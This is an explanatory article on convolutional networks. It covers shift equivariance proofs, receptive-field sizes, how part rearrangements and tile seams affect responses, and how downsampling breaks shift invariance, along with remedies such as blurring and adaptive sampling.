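# Convolutional networks and rearranged features: equivariance, pooling, and what visual explanations keep

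## What a convolutional network computes and what a visual explanation shows

A convolutional neural network processes an image by applying the same small filters at every position. Researchers developed these networks in the 1980s, at first for speech and handwriting. After 2012 they became the standard way to classify photographs, though newer architectures have replaced them for some purposes.

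If someone edits a photograph of a face to put the mouth above the nose and the eyes below it, every part is still there, but a person notices the change at once. Some researchers use the name "Picasso problem" for the question of whether a network that recognises faces would give a different answer for the edited photograph. A second question is whether the swap would appear in a picture of the network's internal state. The two questions can have different answers, and both depend on what happens to information about position as an image passes through the network.

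### From pixels to class scores

The input is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights that the network acquires in training. A filter 3 pixels wide and 3 high has 27 weights, nine for each colour. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under the filter, sums the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

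y(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c)

Here x is the image, i and j are the row and column, and the sum runs over the offsets u and v inside the filter and over the colours c. The weights w do not depend on i or j, so the filter applies the same computation at every position. The grid of responses y is the filter's feature map, or channel. A filter whose weights match a dark spot on a lighter background gives a high response wherever the image has such a spot, and would do so at both pupils of the face. Sharing weights also reduces the number needed. A single unit connected to every pixel of a 100 by 100 grey image needs 10,000 weights, while a 5 by 5 filter needs 25 for the whole image.

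A nonlinearity follows, usually one that replaces negative responses with zero. Without it, a stack of such layers could compute only what one large weighted sum can. Many networks then downsample, keeping fewer positions. A pooling layer does this by replacing each block of responses, such as a 2 by 2 block, with its average or maximum. A convolution with a stride of 2 does it by moving the filter two positions at a time.

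Deeper layers repeat these steps on feature maps instead of pixels. A 3 by 3 filter in the second layer spans all the channels of the first, so it has 576 weights if the first layer has 64 channels. The filter can combine the response to a dark spot with the response to a curved edge just above the spot.

At the end, the network turns its last feature maps into one score per class. Older designs use fully connected layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for every position of every channel. Many later designs use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean over all positions, and compute each class score as a weighted sum of those means. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The choice matters for the altered face because a fully connected layer can weigh a mouth response near the top differently from one near the bottom, whereas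 the mean is the same wherever in the map the response lies.

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang argued in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011) that after several rounds of downsampling, the positions of high-level parts such as a nose and a mouth are too uncertain for the network to compute the precise spatial relations needed to identify a face. They proposed "capsules", groups of units that each output a part's position and orientation along with the probability that the part is present. A mouth capsule and a nose capsule would each predict where the whole face lies, and a face capsule would become active only if the predictions agreed. In the swapped face, they should disagree. Hinton made the same objection to pooling in *Convolutional neural networks for hand-written digit recognition*, a lecture for a machine learning course, where he argued that each level adds a little tolerance to shifts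 and that after several levels the precise positions are lost. Both arguments are based on the network's design, not on measurements of a trained classifier. They also concern precise relations, such as those needed to tell two sisters apart, and detecting that a mouth is above the eyes takes much coarser information.

### How much of the image one response covers

A single response can depend on both the eyes and the mouth only if it reaches that far. The region of the input image that can affect a response is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its size for a network whose layers form a single chain. If layer 1 has a filter k₁ positions wide and stride s₁, layer 2 has k₂ and s₂, and so on, with pooling windows counting as filters, then the width of the receptive field in pixels is

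r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

Each layer adds k − 1 steps, and the length of a step is the product of all the earlier strides. Three filters of width 3 with stride 1 therefore give fields of 3, 5 and 7 pixels. Downsampling between the convolutions makes the growth faster:

| Layer | Width | Stride | Length of a step, in pixels | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
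| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 |

In this small network, each response in the third convolution depends on an 18-by-18-pixel patch of the image. If the eyes in the photograph are 60 pixels from the mouth, no response in that layer can depend on both.

Real classifiers have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues computed widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16 (2014), 483 for ResNet-50 (2015) and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2 (2016). The last two are wider than a 224-pixel image, so every response in those networks' final feature maps can in principle depend on every pixel. The networks have a combined stride of 32, so the receptive fields of neighbouring responses in the final maps have centres 32 pixels apart.

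The pixels in a receptive field do not all influence the response equally. In a single row of pixels, three layers of width 3 give a field seven pixels wide. The outermost pixel can affect the response by one route, the next by three, the next by six, and the central pixel by seven. Central pixels have more influence because they have more routes. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "effective receptive field" for this distribution of influence, and showed that it has a Gaussian shape and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. The formula for field size therefore gives an upper limit. A field wide enough for the whole face allows one response to depend on how the face is put together, but does not guarantee that it will.

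A vision transformer, the main newer alternative, cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector that includes a code for its position. Attention then computes a new vector for each patch as a weighted mix of vectors from all the patches, so even the first layer can relate an eye to a mouth on the far side of the image.

### Equivariance, invariance and permutation invariance

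Three easily confused properties describe what happens to an output when features move. T denotes an operation that shifts an image or a feature map by a fixed amount.

*Translation equivariance* means that shifting the input shifts the feature map by the same amount and changes nothing else:

f(Tx) = T f(x)

An equivariant layer keeps information about position because its responses move with the features. As *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) puts it, shifting an image and then applying the layers gives the same result as applying the layers and then shifting the feature maps, except for edge effects. This property follows from the shared weights, and Weiler explains in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* that equivariance also requires shared weights.

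*Translation invariance* means that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged:

g(Tx) = g(x)

Ideally, a class score is invariant to translation, since a cat remains a cat when it moves to the left. Hinton warned in his lecture against crediting convolution with this invariance. Copying a detector to every position makes the responses equivariant. It makes only the network's knowledge invariant, in the sense that a detector learned in one place is available in all the others.

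*Permutation invariance* means that the output stays the same however one reorders the positions of a feature map. With P for any such reordering and z for the feature map,

h(Pz) = h(z)

If there are several channels, P moves all the responses at a position together.

A small example distinguishes translation invariance from permutation invariance. Put a feature map with responses 5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 on a ring of six positions, so that no response is lost when the map shifts. Its mean is 7/6, and multiplying each response by its right-hand neighbour and adding the products gives 10. Shifting the map two places, to 0, 0, 5, 2, 0, 0, changes neither summary, and the same is true of any other shift, so both are translation invariant. Reordering it to 5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 leaves the mean at 7/6 but reduces the sum of products to zero. A translation-invariant output can therefore depend heavily on where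 features lie relative to one another. Any permutation-invariant output is also translation invariant, because a shift on the ring is a reordering.

When equivariant layers f are followed by an invariant summary g, a shift T of the whole face leaves the score unchanged, because g(f(Tx)) = g(T f(x)) = g(f(x)). This does not determine whether the score changes when the eyes and mouth are swapped, since no single shift of the image can swap them. Permutation invariance does not determine it either, because the permutation P reorders responses in a feature map, while the swap reorders pixels. The two are equivalent only for responses whose receptive fields lie inside a region that moved as a unit. For example, if a 40-pixel patch around an eye moves, the response from an 18-pixel field in the middle of the patch reappears at the new location. A 212-pixel field also includes the patch's new surroundings,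 so its response may have a value that occurred nowhere in the original map.

### Three kinds of picture, and the difference between retained and used

Researchers visualize what happens inside a network in three main ways. A *reconstruction from activations* is an image computed from one layer's responses to a particular photograph, often by searching for a pre-image, which is any image that produces those same responses. A *feature visualization* is an image optimized, typically from random noise, to make a chosen unit, channel or class score respond strongly. An *attribution map* is a heatmap over a particular photograph that assigns each region a share of the responsibility for an output. These names are not fully settled, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) note in *Feature Visualization* that attribution has also been called "feature visualization".

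Interpreting any of these pictures requires distinguishing the information a representation retains from the information the output uses. A representation *retains* information if someone can recover it from the representation. The output *uses* information if changing that information changes the output. Suppose the last feature maps of a network contain a strong mouth response near the top, and the network then averages each map. The maps retain the mouth's position, since anyone with access to them can read it off, but the class scores do not use it because they depend only on the averages.

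The output cannot use information that an earlier layer has discarded. The score is a function of the full set of responses at any earlier layer, so if two images receive different scores, their responses must differ at every earlier layer. But showing that a layer retains information does not show that the output uses it.

Reconstructions bear on the first question. Olah and colleagues describe this kind of inversion as helping to understand what information a model keeps and what it discards. If a reconstruction of the altered face has the mouth on top, the layer kept that information, since a built-in preference for ordinary faces is very unlikely to have produced it. A jumbled reconstruction is harder to interpret. The layer may have discarded the arrangement, so that many images fit equally well and the search stopped at one of them. Or the layer may have kept the arrangement and the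 search failed to recover it.

An attribution map explains a particular output, so it addresses what the network uses, but giving the eyes and the mouth separate shares does not describe the relation between them. A feature visualization does not start from a particular face, so it cannot show the effect of swapping features in one. If it contains a well-formed face, that arrangement is enough to excite the chosen unit, but a scrambled face might excite it just as much. Olah and colleagues explain that optimization without constraints yields an image full of high-frequency noise, so researchers add constraints, sometimes including a learned model of natural images. Such a model gives the most realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear whether an orderly face came from the network or from the added model.

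The direct way to test whether a network uses the arrangement of parts is to rearrange them and measure the output. However, cutting out the eyes and pasting them below the nose creates seams, which are new edges that the filters respond to, so the seams may partly explain a lower score. The result also depends on which output is measured. If the swap lowers the score for "face" from 9 to 7 while the next-best class stays at 4, the predicted label stays the same even though the score has changed.

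## Why the response moves when a feature moves

The proof that shared weights make a convolution translation equivariant takes a few lines, and it is easiest in one dimension. Take a row of N pixel values and join its ends into a ring, so that a shift pushes nothing off the edge. Let T shift the row s places to the right, which means that (Tx)[i] = x[i − s]. A convolutional layer f with weights w and bias b computes

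f(x)[i] = b + Σ w[u] · x[i + u]

where the sum runs over the offsets u inside the filter. For the shifted row it gives

f(Tx)[i] = b + Σ w[u] · x[i + u − s] = f(x)[i − s]

The right-hand side is the original feature map moved s places to the right, so f(Tx) = T f(x). The second equality holds because neither w nor b depends on i. It holds for any weights, so translation equivariance does not depend on what the filter has learned, as Motyka (2022) points out in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. In two dimensions, i becomes a pair of coordinates and nothing else changes. In deeper layers, the sum also runs over channels, which all shift together.

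A pointwise nonlinearity σ applies the same function to each response separately. If y is a feature map, shifting it and then applying σ gives σ(y[i − s]) at position i, and applying σ first and then shifting gives the same value. For two layers f₁ and f₂, each with its nonlinearity included,

f₂(f₁(Tx)) = f₂(T f₁(x)) = T f₂(f₁(x))

and every further layer passes T outwards in the same way. The proof assumes a ring and a stride of 1, and both downsampling and the padding at real image borders weaken the result.

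A network without shared weights must learn to approximate this behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, note that the first layer of a fully connected network trained on images learns the same features repeatedly at different positions. A convolutional layer doesn't need to learn these copies separately, because it applies the same weights at every position.

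### Why a linear equivariant layer must be a convolution

Conversely, any linear map that commutes with every shift is a convolution. To see why, let W[i, j] be the weight from input position j to output position i, without assuming that weights are shared. If the input is 1 at position j and 0 elsewhere, the output at position i is W[i, j]. After the input shifts by s, the output at position i + s is W[i + s, j + s]. Equivariance requires these two outputs to be equal for every s, so the weight depends only on j − i. Writing it as w[j − i] turns the general sum Σ W[i, j] · x[j] into Σ w[u] · x[i + u], which is a convolution.

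Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, gives the same argument in terms of matrix entries and concludes that weight sharing, besides saving parameters, is the only way for a linear layer to satisfy the symmetry. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long treatment of networks built from symmetries, therefore allows convolution to be defined as a translation-equivariant linear operation. *Restore Translation Using Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a linear layer with a bias is equivariant exactly when its weights are shifted copies of one filter and its bias is the same everywhere.

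When the input shifts, a convolutional filter's output shifts with it, although the filter's weights stay the same. Engineers who study linear time-invariant systems often call such a filter "translation-invariant", which may obscure this equivariance, according to *Applying the convolution theorem to the two-dimensional magnetic inverse problem* (2026).

The proof does not limit the size of the filter. On a row of 224 pixels, a general linear layer has 224², or 50,176, weights. Equivariance reduces them to 224, one for each offset around the ring, and a response may still depend on every pixel. Reducing them to three requires a further choice, to use a filter of width 3. Jespersen likewise treats the small filter as a second assumption, separate from the symmetry. The outputs of a nonlinear equivariant map can also depend on the whole image. *Decomposition of Equivariant Maps via Invariant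 Maps* (2024) shows that any translation-equivariant map is determined by the function that gives its output at one position. Applying that function to shifted copies of the image gives the outputs at the other positions.

### Moving one part and leaving the rest

Everything so far concerns shifts of the whole image, which cannot swap the eyes and mouth of a face. *Geometric Deep Learning* describes a video in which several objects move in different directions. The content of the scene barely changes from one frame to the next, but no translation turns one frame into the other.

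It is tempting to argue that, since convolution is equivariant, each part carries its responses along wherever it goes. A layer on a ring of eight positions shows that this does not follow:

z[i] = max(0, x[i] + x[i + 4] − 3)

This is a convolution with two weights of 1, four places apart, and a bias of −3, followed by the usual nonlinearity, so the proof of equivariance applies to it. The input 0 1 0 0 0 3 0 0 gives a response of 1 at each of the two peaks. If the taller peak moves one place to the left, every response becomes zero. Both peaks keep their heights, but they are now three places apart, and the layer responds to peaks four places apart.

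The argument also requires *locality*, which Kamb and Ganguli (2024) define separately from equivariance in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. A map is local if its output at each position depends only on a fixed neighbourhood of that position in the image. For one response in a network, that neighbourhood is the receptive field.

With both properties, a version of equivariance holds part by part. Suppose that a function g computes each response from the pixels in a window around its position. Equivariance means that g is the same everywhere, and locality means that the window covers only a limited set of offsets. Make a new image x′ by moving one part s places and doing anything at all to the rest. If the window around i lies wholly inside the part, the window around i + s in the new image holds exactly the same pixel values, so

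f(x′)[i + s] = f(x)[i]

Each part can have its own s. Windows that lie wholly over plain background, meaning pixels of one constant value, also give the same response before and after. The remaining windows, which straddle the edge of a part or cover two parts, have no such guarantee. If a part starts and lands on the same plain background, the guarantee can cover more windows, because the blank margin around the part can count as belonging to it.

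*Geometric Deep Learning* uses a softer condition for imperfect shifts, called deformation stability. If τ is a distortion of the image and c(τ) measures how far it is from a pure shift, the output should change by at most a constant times c(τ) times the size of the input. A common choice for c adds up how quickly the displacement varies from point to point. The resulting limit is useful for a face that turns slightly or a sheet of paper that bends, but not for a cut-and-paste swap, because the displacement jumps at the edge of each piece and c is not finite.

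### Two peaks on a ring

A small example makes the limits visible. Keep the ring of eight positions and use the layer

r[i] = max(0, x[i + 1] − x[i])

which responds wherever the input rises from one position to the next, by the amount of the rise. Its receptive field is two positions wide. The table gives its responses for several arrangements of a peak of height 1 and a peak of height 3, along with the sum of the long-range responses z for comparison.

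| Input | Responses r | Sum of r | Sum of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 0 0 3 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 3 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 1 0 0 3 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 3 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 3 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 1 3 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 2 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 3 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 | 0 |

The second row swaps the peaks. The responses 1 and 3 become 3 and 1, and the sum stays at 4. Equivariance alone guarantees this, because the peaks are four places apart on a ring of eight, and swapping them gives the same input as shifting the whole ring by four. The long-range layer therefore keeps its sum as well. The third row is a stronger test because no shift turns the first input into the third. The sum of r is still 4 there because its layer is local, while the sum of z, from the long-range layer, drops from 2 to 0.

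When the peaks are side by side, they interact. In 0 1 3 0 0 0 0 0, the taller peak rises from a neighbour of height 1 instead of 0, so its response is 2 and the sum is 3. With the order reversed, the smaller peak produces no response because the input falls to reach it. The sum is still 3, but the individual responses differ, so a later layer could distinguish the two orders from the responses but not from their sum. A single blank position between the peaks prevents this interaction, since no window then contains both. For a receptive field r pixels wide, the gap must be at least r − 1 pixels. That is 17 pixels for the small network in the previous section, and 211 for the final feature maps of VGG-16, in an image only 224 pixels wide.

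Kamb and Ganguli found the same pattern in trained networks that generate images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, with a network computing at each step how every pixel should change. They worked out the best possible rule for these changes under different restrictions. A rule restricted only by equivariance can produce only shifted copies of whole training images. A rule restricted only by locality can combine patches from different training images, but each patch stays in its original location. A rule restricted by both can place any patch anywhere, so it produces a mosaic of training patches. After they fitted the patch size to the trained networks, the theory closely predicted the networks' individual outputs on four sets of small images. The median r², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted type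 of network on each set.

Like the peaks on the ring, patches in these mosaics constrain each other only when they are close together. In one example, the training set contains only an all-black and an all-white image, and the window is 3 by 3 pixels. The theory allows an enormous number of outputs, but in each one every pixel must have the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. At any one step, two pixels whose neighbourhoods do not overlap change independently. Models trained on pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the theory reproduced these errors case by case. Kamb and Ganguli attribute them to the last stages of generation, when the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide and the number of legs elsewhere in the picture cannot affect what forms in any one part. The theory covers convolutional networks without attention.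 For a network that also had attention layers, which relate distant positions directly, the median r² fell to about 0.77. These networks output an image instead of a class score, so the result shows what local, equivariant layers can coordinate but not how far a classifier relies on arrangement.

### What happens at the seams

The peaks sit on a blank background, which photographs rarely have. A common way to rearrange a photograph is to cut it into square tiles and shuffle them, which leaves seams like those around a pasted eye.

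Applying the same layer r to a smooth hill, 0 1 2 3 3 2 1 0, shows their effect. The responses are 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0, which sum to 3. If the hill is cut into four two-pixel tiles and the second and fourth are swapped, it becomes 0 1 | 1 0 | 3 2 | 2 3. The responses are then 1 0 0 3 0 0 1 0, which sum to 5. The largest response, 3, comes from an edge at the join between the second and third tiles, which the original hill does not have. It is three times as large as any response to the original hill.

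As locality requires, the four windows that each lie within one tile kept their responses of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which moved with the tiles. All of the change comes from the four windows that cross a join, including the one where the ring closes. Their responses added up to 1 before the shuffle and 3 after it. Shuffling also removed the response to the hill's steady rise from its first tile into its second. In a photograph, shuffling likewise breaks any contour that crosses a cut, and the cut adds a straight edge that a later layer may treat as the outline of an object.

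To separate the effect of the new arrangement from that of the false edges where tiles meet, an experimenter can fade the tile borders into a uniform grey. This softens the false edges but also removes image content. The experimenter can also compare the shuffled picture with an unshuffled one that has similar edges, for instance thin lines drawn where the cuts would be. This control matches the false edges only roughly, because the contrast at a real join depends on which tiles meet there.

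### Why larger receptive fields leave less guaranteed

A seam affects more responses with every layer. After one layer of width 3, only windows centred next to the cut contain pixels from both sides. A second such layer combines those altered responses with their neighbours, so the disturbance spreads one more position in each direction, and so on through the network. In a tile m pixels wide, a window r pixels wide fits in m − r + 1 positions along each side if r is no larger than m, and in none if it is larger. The share of responses that move with the tile, guaranteed unchanged, is therefore

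((m − r + 1) / m)²

Cutting a 224-pixel image into a 4-by-4 grid gives tiles of 56 pixels, and an 8-by-8 grid gives tiles of 28. For the three convolutions of the small network in the previous section, and for the final maps of VGG-16, the shares are:

| Receptive field, in pixels | 56-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 86% |
| 8 | 77% | 56% |
| 18 | 49% | 15% |
| 212 | 0% | 0% |

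The figures assume one response per pixel. After downsampling they are approximate, and the tiles must also move by whole multiples of the combined stride. In the final maps of a real classifier, the theorem no longer guarantees that any response moves unchanged with its tile. A response can still do so almost unchanged if it depends only weakly on the pixels near the edge of its receptive field.

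Most of the influence on a response comes from the effective receptive field, a smaller region within the full receptive field. Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of the response with respect to that pixel. They found that this influence has a Gaussian shape, which follows from the number of routes between each pixel and the response. In a stack of layers of width 3 with equal weights and no nonlinearity, a route moves one place left, stays in place or moves one place right at each layer, so the influence has the same distribution as the position of a random walk. Each step has a variance of 2/3, so the standard deviation after n layers is √(2n/3), and the central limit theorem makes the distribution approximately Gaussian.

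With n layers, the theoretical field is 2n + 1 pixels wide. At 24 layers it spans 49 pixels, and the standard deviation of the influence is 4 pixels. At 96 layers, these figures are 193 and 8. Quadrupling the depth therefore makes the theoretical field about four times as wide but only doubles the effective one. Luo and colleagues extended the argument to random weights. In their measurements on untrained networks, the effective size grew roughly as the depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

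Training enlarges the effective field, but it remains much smaller than the theoretical one. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network, which has connections that skip over layers, to classify 32-by-32-pixel images. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, yet its effective field did not fill the image even after training. A second network, trained to label the pixels of street scenes, had a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after, and a circle of that size covers about 7% of the theoretical square. According to their analysis, skip connections make the effective field smaller, while downsampling and filters with gaps between their weights make it larger.

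These widths depend partly on convention, since a Gaussian has no edge. When Luo and colleagues measured how the effective field grows with depth, they counted pixels with more than about 4.6% of the central pixel's influence. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025) uses a cutoff of 1% of the maximum, which for a Gaussian gives a region about a fifth wider. The term is also ambiguous, since *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for every pixel that can possibly affect a response, which is the theoretical field.

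Newer designs still concentrate influence around the centre. *FFNet* (2024) reports that, across 50 photographs, the pixels with the most influence on the central response of the last layer cluster around the middle of the image in two recent networks, ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within windows. Some designers have responded with much larger filters, up to 31 by 31 pixels in a network that *UniConvNet* (2025) describes. Wider influence helps a network relate distant parts of an image, but for the same reason an observer can assume less about how the response changes when a part moves.

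When a part moves on its own, the response at its middle can still be guaranteed to stay nearly the same if it depends mostly on pixels near the center of its receptive field. Suppose each filter in the 24-layer stack averages its three inputs, pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the part is 17 pixels wide. The response at the part's middle has a theoretical field of 49 pixels, which extends well beyond the part on both sides, so it may not stay exactly the same. But the pixels outside the part carry only about 3% of the total weight, so however they change, the response can change by at most about 0.03.

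Trained filters have both positive and negative weights, so they do not simply average their inputs, and contributions that cancel for one image may add up for another. A derivative also describes only small changes around a particular image. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 5) from a distant pixel x has a derivative of zero while x is 0, which suggests the pixel has no influence, but if x rises to 9, the response is 4. Derivatives can therefore miss the effect of a large change, such as replacing an eye with a mouth, and averaging them over many images makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. A small effective field makes it plausible that a part's responses will move with it nearly unchanged, but checking this in a particular network requires comparing its feature maps before and after the move.

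## Where shift equivariance fails: downsampling, borders and padding

The equivariance proof assumes a stride of 1 and an image without borders, and real classifiers meet neither assumption. Downsampling makes a response depend on where a feature falls relative to a coarse grid, and padding at the borders gives the network information about position in the image.

### What a stride of 2 discards

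The rise-detecting layer in the two-peak example turned the input 0 1 0 0 0 3 0 0 into the responses 1 0 0 0 3 0 0 0. Keeping every second position, starting from the first, gives 1 0 3 0. If the input shifts one place to the right, the responses become 0 1 0 0 0 3 0 0, and the same sampling gives 0 0 0 0. Both peaks vanish because their responses now fall on positions that the sampling skips.

After a shift of two places, the sampled responses are 0 1 0 3, which is the first result moved one place. A layer with a stride of 2 is therefore equivariant only for even shifts, and each further downsampling by 2 doubles the interval between the shifts that work. With a combined stride of 32, equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one in 1,024 of all possible shifts. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant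 Again*, found this pattern in a VGG network trained on small photographs. The network's feature maps were exactly equivariant up to the first downsampling step, and the interval then doubled at each pooling layer.

The loss also affects parts that move separately. Moving only the taller peak one place to the left gives the responses 1 0 0 3 0 0 0 0, and sampling leaves 1 0 0 0. The sum after sampling drops from 4 to 1, although each peak produced the same response as before prior to sampling. Shuffling the tiles of a photograph can have the same effect. With a combined stride of 32, the 56-pixel tiles of a 4-by-4 grid become misaligned with the sampling grid when they move one to three places along a row, while the 32-pixel tiles of a 7-by-7 grid stay aligned.

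Engineers call the underlying problem aliasing. Let S be the sum of a row of responses, and let A be the sum at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on minus the sum at the positions between them. The two possible samplings then have the sums

(S + A) / 2 and (S − A) / 2

A measures how strongly the row alternates up and down at every step, which is the fastest oscillation it can hold. In the example, S and A are both 4, so one sampling sums to 4 and the other to 0. If A were zero, the two sums would be equal. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, derive this relation for all frequencies. The relation is a case of the sampling theorem, under which samples capture a signal fully only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency.

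In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) apply the sampling theorem to units that detect parts. A detector that responds only when a part is exactly centered in its receptive field produces isolated spikes, which sampling can miss. A more broadly tuned detector produces a smooth bump wide enough that some samples always fall on it. They prove that if every response between the samples can be interpolated from them, the sum of the samples does not change when the image shifts. The result also holds when parts move by different amounts, as long as each response's receptive field stays within one part.

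### How often a one-pixel shift changed the answer

Azulay and Weiss also measured the effect in trained classifiers, which researchers then commonly assumed were invariant to small shifts because of convolution and pooling. They tested six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network saw 1,000 images in pairs that differed by one pixel in position or size. In the "crop" protocol, they cut a random square from a photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square one pixel diagonally. In the "black" protocol, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it somewhere on a black background and moved it one pixel. A third protocol replaced the black with colours blended from the photograph's edges, and a fourth changed the small picture's size by one pixel instead of moving it.

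The table gives the share of images for which the network's top class changed. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that distribute trained networks.

| Network | Crop | Black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Azulay and Weiss applied a fixed kind of change and counted the failures, rather than searching for a harmful shift in each image, as researchers do when they construct adversarial examples.

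The higher figures come from tests with a small picture on a black background, unlike the photographs in the training set, and further tests showed that this difference strongly affects the results. When the embedded picture was about 220 pixels wide, close to the size that two of the networks expect, about 10% of predictions changed, compared with about 30% for pictures near 100 pixels wide. Even with the crop protocol, the rate was close to zero for photographs that resembled the training images and approached 30% for the least typical ones. Training on random crops therefore seems to make a network tolerate shifts mainly in familiar kinds of picture. ImageNet has a narrow range of these. For example, nearly all its photographs of Tibetan terriers are centered close-ups of the face.

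Two other results point to downsampling as a cause. Classifiers that Azulay and Weiss trained on the early layers of these networks changed their answers less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. They also trained a small network without any downsampling on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as a similar network with downsampling, at around 80%. For large images, a network without any downsampling needs too much computation to be practical.

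These rates also provide a baseline for experiments on arrangement. If moving an eye in a photograph changes the predicted class, the new arrangement may not be the reason, since shifting the whole photograph by a pixel might have changed the class too.

### Blurring first, or choosing the grid

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Early convolutional networks in effect did this with average pooling, which is a simple blur followed by sampling. Max pooling later replaced it in most designs because networks that used it classified better. Zhang noticed that max pooling takes the maximum around every position and then discards most of the results, and that a blur can be added between these steps.

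Zhang's example is the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max pooling over pairs with a stride of 2 gives 0 1 0 1, but after a shift of one place it gives 1 1 1 1. Blurring before sampling, with a weight of ½ on each position and ¼ on each of its two neighbours, gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 before the shift and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 after it. These results are much closer to each other and have the same sum. For a convolution with a stride of 2, Zhang computes the responses at every position, applies the nonlinearity, and then blurs and samples.

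Consistency is the rate at which a network gives two shifted copies of an image the same class. On ImageNet, blurring raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the width of the blur, and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers improved consistency by only 0.6 points.

A blur makes the sums agree, but the individual samples still differ, and the next nonlinearity can make the sums unequal again. With the same blur, the responses 1 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 give the samples 0.5 0 1.5 0, and the shifted responses give 0.25 0.25 0.75 0.75. Both sets sum to 2. If the next layer subtracts 1 and replaces negative values with zero, the first set sums to 0.5 and the second to 0. Chaman and Dokmanić argue that even an ideal blur cannot prevent this. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks, one-pixel shifts still changed about 15% of predictions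 for small pictures on a background.

Chaman and Dokmanić proposed adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses the sampling grid based on the responses. A stride of 2 allows two possible grids for a row and four for an image. The method samples the responses on every grid and keeps the set with the largest norm, the square root of the sum of squared responses. In the two-peak example, it keeps 1 0 3 0 both before and after the shift. Because the kept samples are the same apart from a possible shift, a later nonlinearity cannot introduce any other difference between them.

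The three methods differ when only one part moves. The table shows the sum of the samples in each case:

| Responses before sampling | Fixed grid | Blur, then fixed grid | Adaptive grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 1 0 0 0 3 0 0 (everything shifted) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 (only the taller peak moved) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, the two responses lie on different grids. The adaptive method has to use one grid for the whole row, so it keeps the 3 and discards the 1. A network that is perfectly invariant to shifts of the whole image can therefore still be sensitive to the exact alignment of the image's parts, even if it otherwise ignores their arrangement. Blurring keeps the sum the same in all three cases, at least until the next nonlinearity.

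The adaptive method works as intended for whole-image shifts. Chaman and Dokmanić tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet with shifts that wrap around the image, which removes the effect of borders. The network's consistency was 80.4% with ordinary sampling, 87.9% with the widest blur and 100% with the adaptive grid, which also raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The invariance held before training and on unfamiliar images. When they turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, a network trained on shifted images fell from 97.8% consistency to 84.9%, while the adaptive network stayed at 100%. But with ordinary zero padding and shifted crops, the adaptive ResNet-18 was only 95.1% consistent on CIFAR-10.

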